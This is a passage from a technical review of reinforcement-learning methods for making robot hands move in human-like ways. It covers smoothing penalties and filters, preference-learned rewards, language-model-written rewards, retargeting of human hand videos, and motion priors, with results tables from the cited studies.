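Applying the full penalty weight from the start produced the smoothest motion but reduced the robot's return by almost a third. Gradually raising the weight removed most of the oscillation without reducing the return, which fits the idea that early smoothing interferes with exploration. These results are for one of two learning algorithms. With the other, applying the full weight from the start did no harm on this robot.

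Smoothing also helped when Ahn, Lee and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a physical robot arm. The arm had to stay within ten centimetres of a target for one second. Without smoothing, the policy succeeded every time in simulation but on only 8 per cent of 36 targets on the physical arm, where it oscillated much more. With CAPS it succeeded on 50 per cent, and with the gradual method on 72 per cent. The team did not test a multi-fingered hand, where controlling contact forces may require quicker changes in action than reaching does.

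Filtering the commands is simpler, because it can be added to a policy that has already finished training. *DeXtreme* uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new command $a_t$ with the previous filtered one:

$$\hat a_t = \alpha a_t + (1-\alpha)\hat a_{t-1}$$

Handa and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.15 during training and got the best results on the physical hand with 0.1. At their 30 commands per second, the formula gives:

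| $\alpha$ | Remaining size of a tremble that reverses at every step | Time to complete 90 per cent of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.34 s |
| 0.15 | 8% | 0.47 s |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.73 s |

Stronger filtering therefore makes the hand slower to react, for example when the cube starts to slip. *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026) measured the same trade-off in a robot that copies a person's hand movements. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this filter reduced the average jerk from 33.7 to 7.0 rad/s³, but the robot lagged behind the person.

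Handa and colleagues say the filters made their policies very gentle. Even so, cables on the hand burned or broke, and the hand had to be left idle for a few hours after 10 to 15 trials.

### Two smooth grasps

Penalties on joint velocity and changes of command, like those on jerk, are zero for a hand that keeps still, however oddly it holds a hammer. CAPS and filtering also contain no information about which grip a person would use, though they can affect which grip the policy finds during training.

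Penalties on torque and command size depend on the grip. A torque penalty favours whichever grip needs less effort from the motors, which on a robot hand may not be the one a person would use. A penalty on command size pulls the fingers towards whatever posture the designer has assigned to the zero command, often the middle of each joint's range.

In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, the original task rewards already penalised large commands, yet the fingers twisted around each other and stretched into odd positions. Adding torque and energy penalties reduced unnecessary motion, but some fingers were still twisted or oddly stretched.

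In *DeXtreme*, two groups of policies had the same penalties but moved differently. Policies trained with an automatically widening range of physical conditions tended to cage the cube in their fingers, while the best policy trained with a fixed range moved slightly more naturally and smoothly. Handa and colleagues call this an informal observation, but it complicates the suggestion, based on OpenAI's earlier work, that varied training conditions encourage human-like strategies.

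### Learning a reward from choices between videos

Ding and colleagues mainly propose letting people supply the criterion by choosing between videos. They used 20 simulated tasks, such as catching, stacking blocks and opening doors, nearly all for two Shadow hands. They later dropped three that the policies could not complete reliably.

People can only express a preference between motions that differ, so the researchers trained ten policies for each task, with an extra loss term that pushed each policy's actions away from those of the earlier policies. They selected versions that completed the task and recorded five attempts with each, which gave about 12,300 recordings in the first round.

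Five people then watched pairs of videos of the same task side by side and chose the more human-like one or answered "Not Sure". Each round had 1,000 comparisons at 10 to 20 seconds each, or roughly three to six hours of work. The videos showed whole attempts because the tasks are short and Ding and colleagues expected fragments to be harder to judge.

A neural network learns to predict these choices. It gives each motion $\tau$ a score $r_{\text{HF}}(\tau)$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

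$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{HF}}(\tau_1)-r_{\text{HF}}(\tau_2))}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means that people prefer the motion on the left. When they choose $\tau_1$, the loss is $-\ln P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)$. If the chosen motion scores 1 point higher than the other, the model gives the choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the network to raise the chosen motion's score relative to the other's.

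The network's input covers one hand over eight steps, about a third of a second. Each step includes the hand's 24 joint angles and 20 commands, which makes 352 numbers in all. The input contains nothing about the object or the task, so the same network can score this hand's motion in any task. Like posture distance, though, it doesn't account for how the hand holds the object.

Cutting the videos into eight-step windows turns 1,000 judgements into 100,000 to 200,000 training samples. Each window keeps the label of its whole video, even if the fingers moved oddly only at the end. The samples are also far from independent, so the effective sample size is much closer to 1,000.

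The next stage trains the policies further with a combined reward:

$$\tilde r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, c\, r_{\text{HF}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed weight and $c$ is the average size of the task reward, so the human-likeness term scales with it. The network's scores lie between −1 and 1, so with $\alpha=0.2$, used in one of the experiments, the term can change the reward by up to a fifth of the task reward's average size. The tuned policies then generate new videos and the process repeats, for four rounds in total.

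Ding and colleagues also tried the usual method for language models, which maximises the learned score and penalises the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour. The hands then earned high scores for human-likeness but performed the tasks poorly. The score did not measure task success, so training did little to preserve it.

### Did the hands become more human-like?

The same five people judged the results, with 500 comparisons between tuned and original policies in each row:

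| Policies | Preferred tuned | Preferred original | Not sure | Success, tuned | Success, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, 17 tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | not reported | not reported |
| After four rounds, 17 tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Four new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 0.47 | 0.48 |

After one round, the difference is small enough to be chance. After four, the five judges preferred the tuned policy in 73 per cent of the comparisons where they made a choice, a clear improvement. They saw no clear difference in about half of all comparisons, so the average effect on the motion was modest. Because the judges had also supplied the training data, the result shows that the policies moved closer to their taste. Other viewers might disagree, as the five sometimes did among themselves.

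The effect varied widely by task. With the pen, people preferred the tuned policy in 74 per cent of comparisons and never preferred the original. Success on that task also rose from 0.66 to 0.78, so people may have preferred the tuned policy partly because it was more competent. Greater success doesn't explain the result for handing over an object, where people preferred the tuned policy by 55 to 3 per cent although its success rate fell slightly. In one of the throwing tasks, preferences were evenly split.

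Success fell by 8 percentage points on average. Almost half of that drop comes from one task, turning an object with a single hand, where success fell from 0.98 to 0.40. The reported standard deviation for the 0.98 figure is 0.94, which is impossible for a success rate with that average, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Without this task, average success falls from about 0.53 to 0.48. Success at opening a door inwards also fell sharply, from 0.21 to 0.03.

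On the four new tasks, people chose the tuned policy about two-thirds of the time when they had a preference, and success barely changed. This supports the idea of a reusable reward, but these tasks closely resemble the training tasks, such as catching a pen. Ding and colleagues also ran two tasks on a physical Shadow hand and report smoother, more successful motion after tuning, but they show only two trials per setting.

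Unlike a smoothness penalty, the learned reward can score one still posture higher than another. However, people can only rank motions that the policies already produce. In a task that involved swinging a cup, none of the policies moved in a human-like way, so people could not indicate such a motion by choosing between videos, though a demonstration could have supplied one.

### Preferences in later work

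*DeformPAM* (2024) describes how some researchers in other areas of robotics have since moved from learned reward models to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce preferred examples more often. *EvolvingGrasp* (2025) applies the method to hand poses for grasping. People can choose the poses that look natural to them, or a simulator can test which grasps hold. With the simulator's choices, the model learns to grasp reliably, but it isn't trained to grasp as a human would.

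*DexMani* (2026) derives preferences from human demonstrations of unscrewing caps and rotating objects. It then uses the model learned from them, unchanged, to train policies for four robot hands. One of the tasks, turning a faucet, was not in the demonstrations. *DexMani* mainly tests task success, so it doesn't establish whether people would find the motions more natural. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses a physical arm and treats each human intervention during training as a preference for the correction over the robot's own action.

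Judging videos is slow for people, so *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model instead. The model describes each of two robot videos, including how smooth the motion is and how well the robot appears to control contact and effort, and then must choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model combines these choices into a ranking. An automatic judge could make far more comparisons than five people can, but it would need separate validation on subtle finger movements, which people often found hard to judge.

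### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward function itself. In the Eureka method, GPT-4 writes several candidate rewards as program code, a simulator trains a policy with each, and the model revises the best one using the results. Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, extended this to an Allegro Hand with touch sensors that rotates an object without resting it on the palm. They compared the best rewards from five language models with one that human experts had written. The table shows the human reward and the one that produced the most rotation:

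| | Human-written | Written by Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full rotations per attempt | 4.92 | 5.48 |
| Length of attempt (30 seconds at most) | 27.2 s | 24.1 s |
| Variables in the reward | 66 | 7 |
| Lines of code | 111 | 24 |

These simulation figures imply about 26 per cent faster rotation. An attempt ends early if the hand strays too far from the task, so the shorter attempts suggest less stable control. On the physical hand, however, Field and colleagues report better stability and faster rotation.

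The search selects rewards by the number of rotation steps the policy completes, not by how natural the motion looks. The instructions to the language models did describe a style of movement, in which the fingers let go of the object and take hold again. But a reward that made the fingers move more like a person's would have an advantage only if it also produced more rotation.

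## Turning videos of human hands into robot motions

A recorded human movement can provide a grasp that a robot hand's own training never produced. A camera is a cheaper way to record one than the glove and headset used in the Adroit study, and it leaves the person's hands free. But a video contains no motor commands, and the filmed hand differs from the robot's in shape, joints and strength. Retargeting converts the filmed motion into joint positions for the robot hand, and it has to account for these differences, which are called the embodiment gap.

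### From the camera to joint angles

*DexMV*, Qin and colleagues' 2021 system for the simulated Adroit hand, shows each step of this conversion. A person handles objects inside a frame about 90 centimetres on a side while two depth cameras record from the top front and top left. Each recording lasts about ten seconds, and a person can make about 100 in an hour.

One neural network estimates the object's position and orientation in every frame. It works only on objects specified in advance, so the researchers used household items from a standard set with 3D scans. They represented the hand with MANO, a model with 15 ball joints that each rotate in three ways, giving 45 degrees of freedom. Another network estimates an initial hand pose, and an optimizer then adjusts it until the model's joints line up with those in the image and its surface matches the measured depth.

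Adroit has 24 joints. Moving and turning the whole hand adds six degrees of freedom for both the human and the robot, so retargeting reduces 51 numbers per frame to 30. Part of this reduction is harmless, because the two outer joints of a human finger are hinges that don't need three rotations each. But the human and robot finger segments also differ in length, so copying the joint angles would put the fingertips in the wrong places.

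Qin and colleagues instead compare ten vectors, from the palm to each fingertip and from the palm to the middle segment of each finger. For each frame $t$, they find the robot joint angles $q_t$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\lVert v_i^{\text{human}} - v_i^{\text{robot}}(q_t)\rVert^2 + 0.008\,\lVert q_t-q_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The second term discourages sudden changes between frames. If the vectors are in metres, a jump of 0.1 radians in one joint adds as much to the total as missing one of the ten positions by 9 millimetres. When the researchers removed this term, the demonstrations became much less useful for learning to move a soup can.

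### Why fingertips are not enough

If only the fingertips are matched, since that is where people mostly touch objects, many postures of the robot hand fit equally well. Five fingertip positions are 15 numbers, while Adroit has 22 joints in its fingers and thumb.

In an ordinary grip, a finger with segments of 4.5, 2.5 and 2 centimetres might bend 30 degrees at the knuckle, 60 at the middle joint and 30 at the joint near the tip. Bending the same joints by about 47, 8 and 90 degrees puts the fingertip in the same place, but moves the middle joint 13 millimetres towards the inside of the grip, where the object is. A person couldn't easily form the second posture, but Adroit's separate actuators allow it.

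When Qin and colleagues matched only the fingertips, the retargeted hand lost the bend of the person's fingers and penetrated the object. The five vectors to the middle segments restore most of the missing information, because the two postures put those segments in different places. Demonstrations made with these vectors also led to better learning than those made with fingertip matching alone.

Even so, the objective accounts only for the hand, not the object, so it doesn't prevent a finger from ending up inside the object or just short of touching it.

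### Recovering the motor commands

The joint angles describe where the fingers should be, but imitation methods such as DAPG also need the commands that would move them there. In principle, the torque at each joint follows from its angle, speed and acceleration, but calculating acceleration directly from video amplifies errors. At 30 frames per second, independent errors of 0.01 radians in the joint angle produce spurious accelerations of about 22 rad/s², whereas a smooth one-radian movement lasting a second peaks at less than 6 rad/s².

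To avoid this, the researchers fit a continuous curve with as little jerk as possible to each sequence of joint angles, following the minimum-jerk model of human reaching. They then calculate the torques from the curve and sample it at the simulator's higher rate. The smoothing removes some of the camera error, but also some of the person's real tremor and any sudden impacts, because the fit can't separate them.

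### What the videos added

The first task was relocation, with five household objects instead of a ball and 100 demonstrations per object. Success means that the object ends up within ten centimetres of the target, which is fairly lenient. The table compares reinforcement learning alone with DAPG and with SOIL, the method that imitates states without recorded actions:

| Object | Reinforcement learning alone | DAPG | SOIL |
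|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | 6% | 93% | 33% |
| Sugar box | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Soup can | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Clamp | 51% | 100% | 89% |
| Mug | 49% | 100% | 71% |

These are averages over only three training runs. The 67 per cent for the soup can has a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The sugar box result for SOIL has the same pattern. A third imitation method, GAIL+, did about as well as reinforcement learning alone, so having demonstrations wasn't enough to improve the results.

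More videos also led to higher success rates. In a separate test with the soup can, SOIL succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts after 800 iterations with 100 demonstrations, 59 per cent with 50 and 36 per cent with ten. Without demonstrations, the success rate was 13 per cent. In a pouring task, DAPG got an average of 27 per cent of the particles into the container, while reinforcement learning alone got almost none in. DAPG also did best at placing a banana in a mug.

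Qin and colleagues write that the estimated hand poses help policies learn natural behaviour, but their scores measure only task performance. Like the Adroit rewards, theirs consist mainly of distances and task bonuses, so they don't keep the fingers close to the human posture once DAPG's imitation term has faded.

### Keeping the human motion in the reward

Motion tracking avoids this fading by rewarding the policy throughout training for staying close to a reference motion. *ViViDex* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a single video per object, whereas *DexMV* used about 100. Its retargeting method resembles *DexMV*'s, and the paper describes the resulting motions as visually plausible but not physically plausible, so reinforcement learning then has to turn them into movements that work.

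While the hand approaches the object, the reward depends on how close the fingertips are to their reference positions. Once the hand reaches its pre-grasp position, the reward becomes

$$r = 4\,r_{\text{hand}} + 10\,r_{\text{object}} + 0.5\,n_{\text{contact}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{lifted}]$$

where $r_{\text{hand}}$ and $r_{\text{object}}$ increase as the fingertips and the object get closer to the reference, $n_{\text{contact}}$ is the number of fingertips touching the object, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for lifting it. The researchers tested what happens when the fingertip reward applies during only one of the two stages, using a simulated Allegro hand:

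| When the fingertip reward applies | Task success | Average fingertip error | Time with error below 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only during manipulation | 0% | 21 cm | 0% |
| Only during the approach | 100% | 7.7 cm | 32% |
| Throughout | 100% | 3.2 cm | 79% |

The last two rows directly demonstrate underspecification. Both policies always completed the task, but Chen, Chen and colleagues report that the one without a fingertip reward during manipulation moved its fingers unnaturally. The fingertip errors confirm that the hand departed from the human reference, but they don't measure how natural its motion looked.

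With the fingertip reward, the object followed its path more closely in this study. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data*. They trained two simulated Shadow hands to move and open objects such as boxes, laptops and a microwave. A model trained on human recordings supplied the wrist motion, which the policy could adjust by up to four centimetres. Reinforcement learning found the finger motion, with a reward only for moving the object along its path. Averaged over nine objects, the policy completed 72 per cent of the path, but only 46 per cent when it was also rewarded for matching human fingertips.

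Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the embodiment gap makes human finger motion unsuitable for training the robot's fingers. Their tasks were also harder than lifting one object with one hand, so errors in the fingertip targets probably hurt performance more. On a physical robot, the policies with free fingers completed 64 to 100 per cent of the path for six objects, so success doesn't require copying finger motion. But the researchers had to filter the commands to reduce finger jitter, and they don't report whether the grasps looked human.

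### Retargeting the hand and the object together

The conflict between matching human fingertip positions and succeeding at the task might arise because those positions are wrong for the robot. A human fingertip position matters because of where it places the finger on the object, and a robot finger of a different size may need a different position to make the same contact. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (Feng, Leung and colleagues, 2026) presents REGRIND, which for this reason retargets the hand relative to the object.

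It starts from a single demonstration. In each frame, the method takes 21 points on the human hand and 50 on the object, and connects neighbouring points into a mesh of tetrahedra. It builds a second mesh with the robot's hand and the same object points. For each point $i$, with position $p_i$ and a set of neighbours $N_i$, it calculates

$$L_i = p_i - \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}p_j$$

This is the point's offset from the average position of its neighbours. The deformation energy adds up how much these offsets differ between the two meshes:

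$$D = \sum_i\lVert L_i^{\text{human}} - L_i^{\text{robot}}\rVert$$

If a fingertip moves a centimetre out of place, its own offset changes by a centimetre, and the offset of a neighbour with ten connections changes by a millimetre. Many of a fingertip's neighbours may be points on the object, so the energy penalises a finger that moves out of position relative to the object. The optimizer minimises this energy plus a smoothness term like the one in *DexMV*, subject to joint limits, joint speed limits, and the constraint that the hand may not penetrate the object or the table.

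The result still lacks grip force because the fingers' target positions end at the object's surface, so the robot would touch the scissors correctly but then drop them.

### Learning corrections to one demonstration

REGRIND supplies the missing force with a residual policy, which outputs corrections to the reference motion. At each step, the target for the joints is

$$q_t^{\text{target}} = \bar q_t + \alpha\odot\pi(\bar q_t, o_t)$$

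where $\bar q_t$ is the retargeted posture, $o_t$ is what the policy observes, and $\alpha$ scales the correction for each joint ($\odot$ multiplies them joint by joint). At the start of training, the average correction is zero, so the hand attempts the human movement from the first trial.

The main reward depends on the average distance $\epsilon$ between points on the object and their positions in the demonstration:

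$$r_{\text{object}} = 1.5\,e^{-\epsilon/0.02}$$

An error of five millimetres gives a reward of about 1.2 per step, and an error of five centimetres gives only 0.12. Other terms reward matching the object's speed, and two very small ones concern the wrist. As with the Adroit rewards, no term compares the fingers with the human posture, yet Feng and colleagues describe the resulting motion as fluid and human-like.

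The structure of the policy probably explains this. A correction of zero leaves the hand in the demonstrated posture, so penalising large corrections favours human-like finger postures. REGRIND also discourages abrupt changes in the corrections. It therefore specifies finger motion without a separate reward.

Each training attempt also starts at a random point in the demonstration, so the hand may start above the table or already holding the scissors. The policy can therefore learn to open and close the blades before it can reliably pick up the scissors, without first having to get through every earlier stage by luck. An attempt ends early if the object strays more than 15 centimetres from its reference position.

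These starting points only help if they are physically possible. If a finger begins inside the handle, the simulator forces the two apart violently, and the policy may learn from that motion instead of from a grasp. Object-aware retargeting therefore improves both the motion the policy corrects and the states it learns from.

### Scissors and screwdrivers

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two physical hands, the 16-joint LEAP hand and the 20-joint Wuji hand, both mounted on a robot arm. They trained the policies in simulation, with no further training on the robots.

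For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the retargeting method from DexMachina, an earlier system, in their own framework. It matches the hand without considering the object and afterwards uses a simulator to push the fingers out of it. The reinforcement learning was the same for both, so the comparison mostly isolates the retargeting. Each hardware result comes from ten trials:

| Task | Object-aware, simulation | Hand-only, simulation | Object-aware, hardware | Hand-only, hardware |
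|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, LEAP | 99.8% | 22.3% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Screwdriver, LEAP | 99.7% | 99.7% | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Scissors, Wuji | 98.7% | 0% | 0 of 10 | not tested |
| Screwdriver, Wuji | 98.8% | 99.3% | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The screwdriver results are the most informative, because both methods succeeded almost every time in simulation. On the physical LEAP hand, the difference between ten successes and two is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between nine and five on the Wuji hand could be chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that the hand-only policies exploited errors in the simulator. With these policies, the physical robot grasped unstably and moved so aggressively that it overshot or hit the table.

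A third version used simple inverse kinematics, which finds joint angles that put points on the hand in the desired positions. It didn't move the fingers out of the object where they overlapped it, and it succeeded in at most about 3 per cent of simulated attempts at any task.

These results suggest that a human-like grasp can make a policy more reliable on hardware. But the object-aware references are also more physically plausible, and the experiment can't separate the effect of plausibility from that of human likeness. The researchers report no measurements or ratings of naturalness. The tests are also easier than actual tool use, since neither involves cutting paper or driving a screw. The scissors only have to open and close by 20 degrees in the air, and the screwdriver has to make one full turn while upright.

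In *TopoRetarget*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retargeting more directly. Their method uses a similar mesh but gives nearby points more weight. They compared it with OmniRetarget, the object-aware method that REGRIND adapts, and with three methods that match only the hand. They measured contact on one dataset, then used policies in simulation to track 32 recordings of everyday handling and 32 of pen spinning.

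| Retargeting | Contact position error | Deepest penetration | Success, everyday handling | Success, pen spinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoRetarget | 7.7 mm | 1.1 mm | 27 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| OmniRetarget | 14.2 mm | 1.2 mm | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Mink (hand only) | 14.1 mm | 20.1 mm | 24 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| DexPilot (hand only) | 14.1 mm | 11.9 mm | 24 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| GeoRT (hand only) | 26.8 mm | 22.2 mm | 24 of 32 | 10 of 32 |

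For everyday handling, the hand-only methods did almost as well as TopoRetarget and better than OmniRetarget. Apparently, a policy can correct a poor reference if it only has to close the hand and hold on. In pen spinning, the contacts keep changing and often involve the sides of the fingers, so a good reference matters much more.

Keeping the fingers out of the object isn't enough either. OmniRetarget did that nearly as well as TopoRetarget, but its contacts were twice as far from the right place. REGRIND still succeeded with a method based on OmniRetarget, perhaps partly because Feng and colleagues placed the points for the scissors only where the fingers touch the handles.

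### Learning from a single ordinary video

REGRIND needs accurate recordings. For the screwdriver, four cameras filmed the hand while a motion capture system tracked the object. *DexMan* (Hsieh, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from one ordinary colour video, without depth measurements or a scan of the object. Neural networks estimate the depth, build a 3D model of the object from the first frame, and track the object and both hands. A simulated humanoid robot with two Shadow hands then learns to reproduce the movement.

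Each of these estimates introduces errors. In the reconstructed motion, the hand may pass through the object or close on empty space beside it. A policy that copies this motion exactly can't hold the object, and one that imitates it more loosely may learn to avoid touching the object at all, because a failed grasp disturbs the object and lowers the reward.

Hsieh and colleagues therefore reward contact at particular places. For every point on the human hand that comes close to the object, they find the nearest point on the object's surface. The robot receives a reward for bringing the corresponding part of its own hand there:

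$$R_{\text{contact}} \propto \sum_j w_j\left(1+\gamma_j\,n_j\cdot d_j\right)e^{-\lambda\lVert p_j-v_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $p_j$ is the point on the robot hand and $v_j$ the point on the object. The vector $n_j$ points outwards from the robot's skin, and $d_j$ points from the hand towards the contact. Their dot product is 1 when the correct side of the finger faces the object and −1 when the back does. With $\gamma_j=0.5$, for example, the reward for contact with the correct side is three times the reward for contact with the back at the same distance. The reward also increases once the object leaves the table.

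The contact points move with the object, so they remain valid if the robot shifts or turns it. They also guide the robot more specifically than a reward for touching the nearest surface, which it could earn by resting a finger anywhere on the object.

With 50 real videos, the full method succeeded in 27.4 per cent of attempts. Success fell to 7.2 per cent without the contact reward, but only to 18.4 per cent without the reward for the object's path. With 50 videos from Veo 3, a video-generating model, success was 39 per cent with the contact reward and 7.8 per cent without it. An attempt fails if the object is ever more than three centimetres or about 29 degrees from its reference, so the test is stricter than the relocation test in *DexMV*.

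Noise isn't the only obstacle. Even with accurate motion capture data, *DexMan* succeeded in only 44.3 per cent of attempts in a separate test, compared with 25.3 per cent for ManipTrans, an earlier method. All of these results come from simulation.

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their system prioritizes task completion over naturalness and that its movements deviate from the human ones. Part of the deviation may arise because the retargeting calculates the finger joint angles from only the five fingertip positions. The contact reward can correct where a finger touches the object, but it doesn't specify how the rest of the finger bends.

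### What each method takes from the person

The methods differ in how much of the human movement they use and in how firmly they hold the robot to it:

| Method | Taken from the human recording | What keeps the fingers close to it |
|---|---|---|
| *DexMV* | fingertips, finger bend, object path | an imitation term that fades |
| *ViViDex* | fingertips, object path | a reward throughout training |
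| Chen, Wang and colleagues | wrist motion, object path | nothing |
| *DexMan* | hand motion, contact points, object path | rewards and a residual policy |
| REGRIND | hand position relative to the object, object path | a residual policy and the starting states |
| *TopoRetarget* | the same, plus finger directions | a residual policy and rewards for finger position |

*DexLink* (2026) uses even less, giving its policies only single hand-object poses as waypoints, such as the same grasp with the object on the table and then in the air. The designer must therefore choose the timing. In a hammer task, a faster motion raised the force of impact from about 4 to about 7.5 newtons.

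A reward for the object's path alone can be enough to complete a task, but it leaves the fingers as free as the Adroit rewards do. Contact points restrict where the fingers end up without fixing their posture or speed. Full finger motion specifies the style most completely, but it passes on the most errors from the recording and the retargeting. Preserving the hand's relation to the object seems the most promising way to get natural motion that also completes the task, because the joint angles can change where the robot's proportions require it.

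### Where the conversion fails

Errors start when cameras track the hand. When Qin and colleagues improved their hand tracking, the average joint error on a test dataset fell from 41.7 to 32.5 (presumably millimetres). Success at moving the soup can rose from 67 to 93 per cent, but with three training runs per setting, a single failed run could account for most of that gain. More video doesn't necessarily make up for poor tracking. Pei cites a comparison in which 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful for training a robot model than two million hours of web video.

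Accurate tracking doesn't remove the embodiment gap. The LEAP hand is too big to hold normal scissors the way a person does, so Feng and colleagues printed a pair twice the usual size. In *DexMan*, the robot failed to lift a guitar because its arms were shorter than the demonstrator's. It started with a reasonable grip, but its arms ended up in awkward positions and it lost its hold. Pei's definition of the embodiment gap also includes the hardware's timing and dynamics, which no retargeted posture can correct. *Weave* (2026) points out that a robot can match a human pose and still be unable to have the intended effect on the object.

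Video doesn't record friction or force, so the policy has to find the right force in simulation, where the friction and the shape of the contact surfaces are only approximate. Feng and colleagues varied the friction by up to 50 per cent during training and modelled the delay of the real motors. The Wuji hand still failed all ten real scissors trials, after succeeding 98.7 per cent of the time in simulation. Feng and colleagues suspect an inaccurate 3D model of the scissors and the hand's motors, which don't yield when something pushes against the fingers. Even the successful policies relied on a nine-camera motion capture system to locate the object.

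A single reference also limits the strategies a robot can learn from it. To cover more situations, REGRIND shifts the start of the demonstration by up to five centimetres and turns it by up to 30 degrees, moving the hand and object together. The physical robots succeeded in 27 of 30 trials over three tasks with new starting positions in this range. But every shifted copy contains the same finger motion. If the scissors lie with their handles facing away, a person might turn them first or use the other hand, but the recording includes neither option.

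## Motion priors learned from recorded hand movement

A motion prior is a model or constraint, learned from recorded hand movement, that makes human-like motions more likely during training. A demonstration of one task, such as opening scissors, gives a robot little guidance on another, such as lifting a teapot. A motion prior can still help with the unrecorded task because a person's fingers bend together in similar ways in both.

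Designers can build a motion prior into the initial policy, the action space, the exploration noise, or the reward. Restricting the action space permanently rules out some postures. A prior in the exploration noise only changes which postures the policy tries, and which ones it keeps still depends on the reward.

### How human fingers move together

Many of these methods rely on postural synergies, combinations of joint movements that tend to occur together. *EigenDEXplore* traces the idea to a 1998 study in which Santello, Flanders and Soechting showed that a few coordinated patterns account for much of the variation in human grasping postures. *LAMP* cites a 2014 study of two-handed object handling in which four components explained over 95 per cent of the variation in 15 joint measurements.

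The number of components needed depends on the hand and the recordings. *EigenDEXplore* uses a dataset covering more than 15,000 everyday tasks. Retaining 90 per cent of the variance takes nine components on a 22-joint robot hand and six on a 12-joint hand.

Synergies matter for exploration because a grip needs several joints to close at once. Suppose the noise on joint $i$ is

$$\epsilon_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i\right)$$

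where $c$ is a random number shared by all the joints, $u_i$ is a separate random number for each joint, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The noise on every joint has standard deviation $\sigma$ whatever the value of $\rho$, which only sets how strongly the joints move together. The table shows how often five joints would all close by at least $\sigma$ in the same step, and how often the index finger's joint would open by that much while the other four close.

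| Noise | All five close | Index opens, other four close |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ($\rho=0$) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half shared ($\rho=0.5$) | 1 in 67 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Fully shared ($\rho=1$) | 1 in 6 | never |

When half the noise variance is shared, the policy produces a whole-hand closing movement about 150 times as often as with independent noise, but it produces pointing about a third as often. Fully shared noise makes pointing impossible to discover, which is a problem if the task requires it.

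### Starting from a policy that imitates people

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors*, present AffordDex, which puts the prior in the starting policy. A simulated Shadow hand first learns to follow about 2,200 recordings of people's right hands. For each tracked point $f$ on the hand, it receives a reward of

$$w_f\, e^{-\lambda_f\lVert j_f^{\text{robot}} - j_f^{\text{human}}\rVert^2}$$

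where $j_f$ is the position of the point, $w_f$ its weight, and $\lambda_f$ is 40 for the middle joints and 50 for the base joints. If the positions are in metres, a middle joint that is five centimetres out of place still earns 90 per cent of the full amount. This stage therefore probably teaches the general form of human movement more than exact postures. A small penalty on mechanical power discourages jerky motion.

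The researchers then freeze this policy and train a second network to correct its commands for each object. The reward depends on the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to its target, with a bonus for success. It also penalises fingertips that come close to parts people shouldn't touch, such as a knife blade. A vision-language model identifies these parts from pictures of the object. None of the reward terms concerns finger posture or limits the size of the corrections. Only the frozen policy favours a human-like grasp, and large enough corrections could override it.

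AffordDex is the only one of the four main systems here with an explicit measure of human-likeness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro uses video to rate each grasp's path, smoothness and joint coordination, apparently out of 10. The table shows results for objects from the training set, with policies that receive the object's exact position. The researchers added their imitation stage to UniDexGrasp++, an earlier grasping method.

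| Policy | Success | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|---|
| AffordDex without imitation or avoided parts | 85.4% | 5.2 |
| With imitation | 87.9% | 8.2 |
| With imitation and avoided parts | 89.2% | 8.6 |
| UniDexGrasp++ | 87.9% | 5.4 |
| UniDexGrasp++ with imitation | 88.2% | 7.8 |

Imitation raised the score of UniDexGrasp++ by 2.4 points but its success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Evidently, hands can move very differently and still lift objects almost equally well, as one would expect if the reward doesn't specify how the fingers move.

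The score warrants some caution because Zhao and colleagues don't report how well it agrees with human ratings. In the camera-based version, penalising contact with the wrong parts raised the score from 5.6 to 7.2 without any human motion data. Keeping the fingers off a blade may have made the motion more natural, or Gemini may give higher ratings to hands that hold objects sensibly. All results come from simulation.

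The same comparison includes DAPG, which succeeded in 20.8 per cent of grasps, slightly fewer than the 24.3 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. Its demonstrations came from a motion planner instead of people, so the result is only weak evidence about human data. However, it shows that DAPG's large advantage on the four Adroit tasks doesn't always extend to a policy that must grasp more than 3,000 different objects.

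### Giving the policy fewer commands

*LAMP* restricts the commands its policies can give. The policies control a physical hand with six joints but specify the whole hand's posture with only two numbers.

Two neural networks make this possible. An encoder takes the last eight hand targets and predicts a point $\mu_t$ on a two-dimensional map of hand postures. A decoder $D$ converts any point on the map into targets for all six joints. The two networks learn together to reproduce the next hand target in recorded demonstrations, with a penalty that keeps the map compact and smooth. After that they stay fixed, and the hand's next target is

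$$\hat h_{t+1} = D(\mu_t + \Delta z_t + s\,\rho_t)$$

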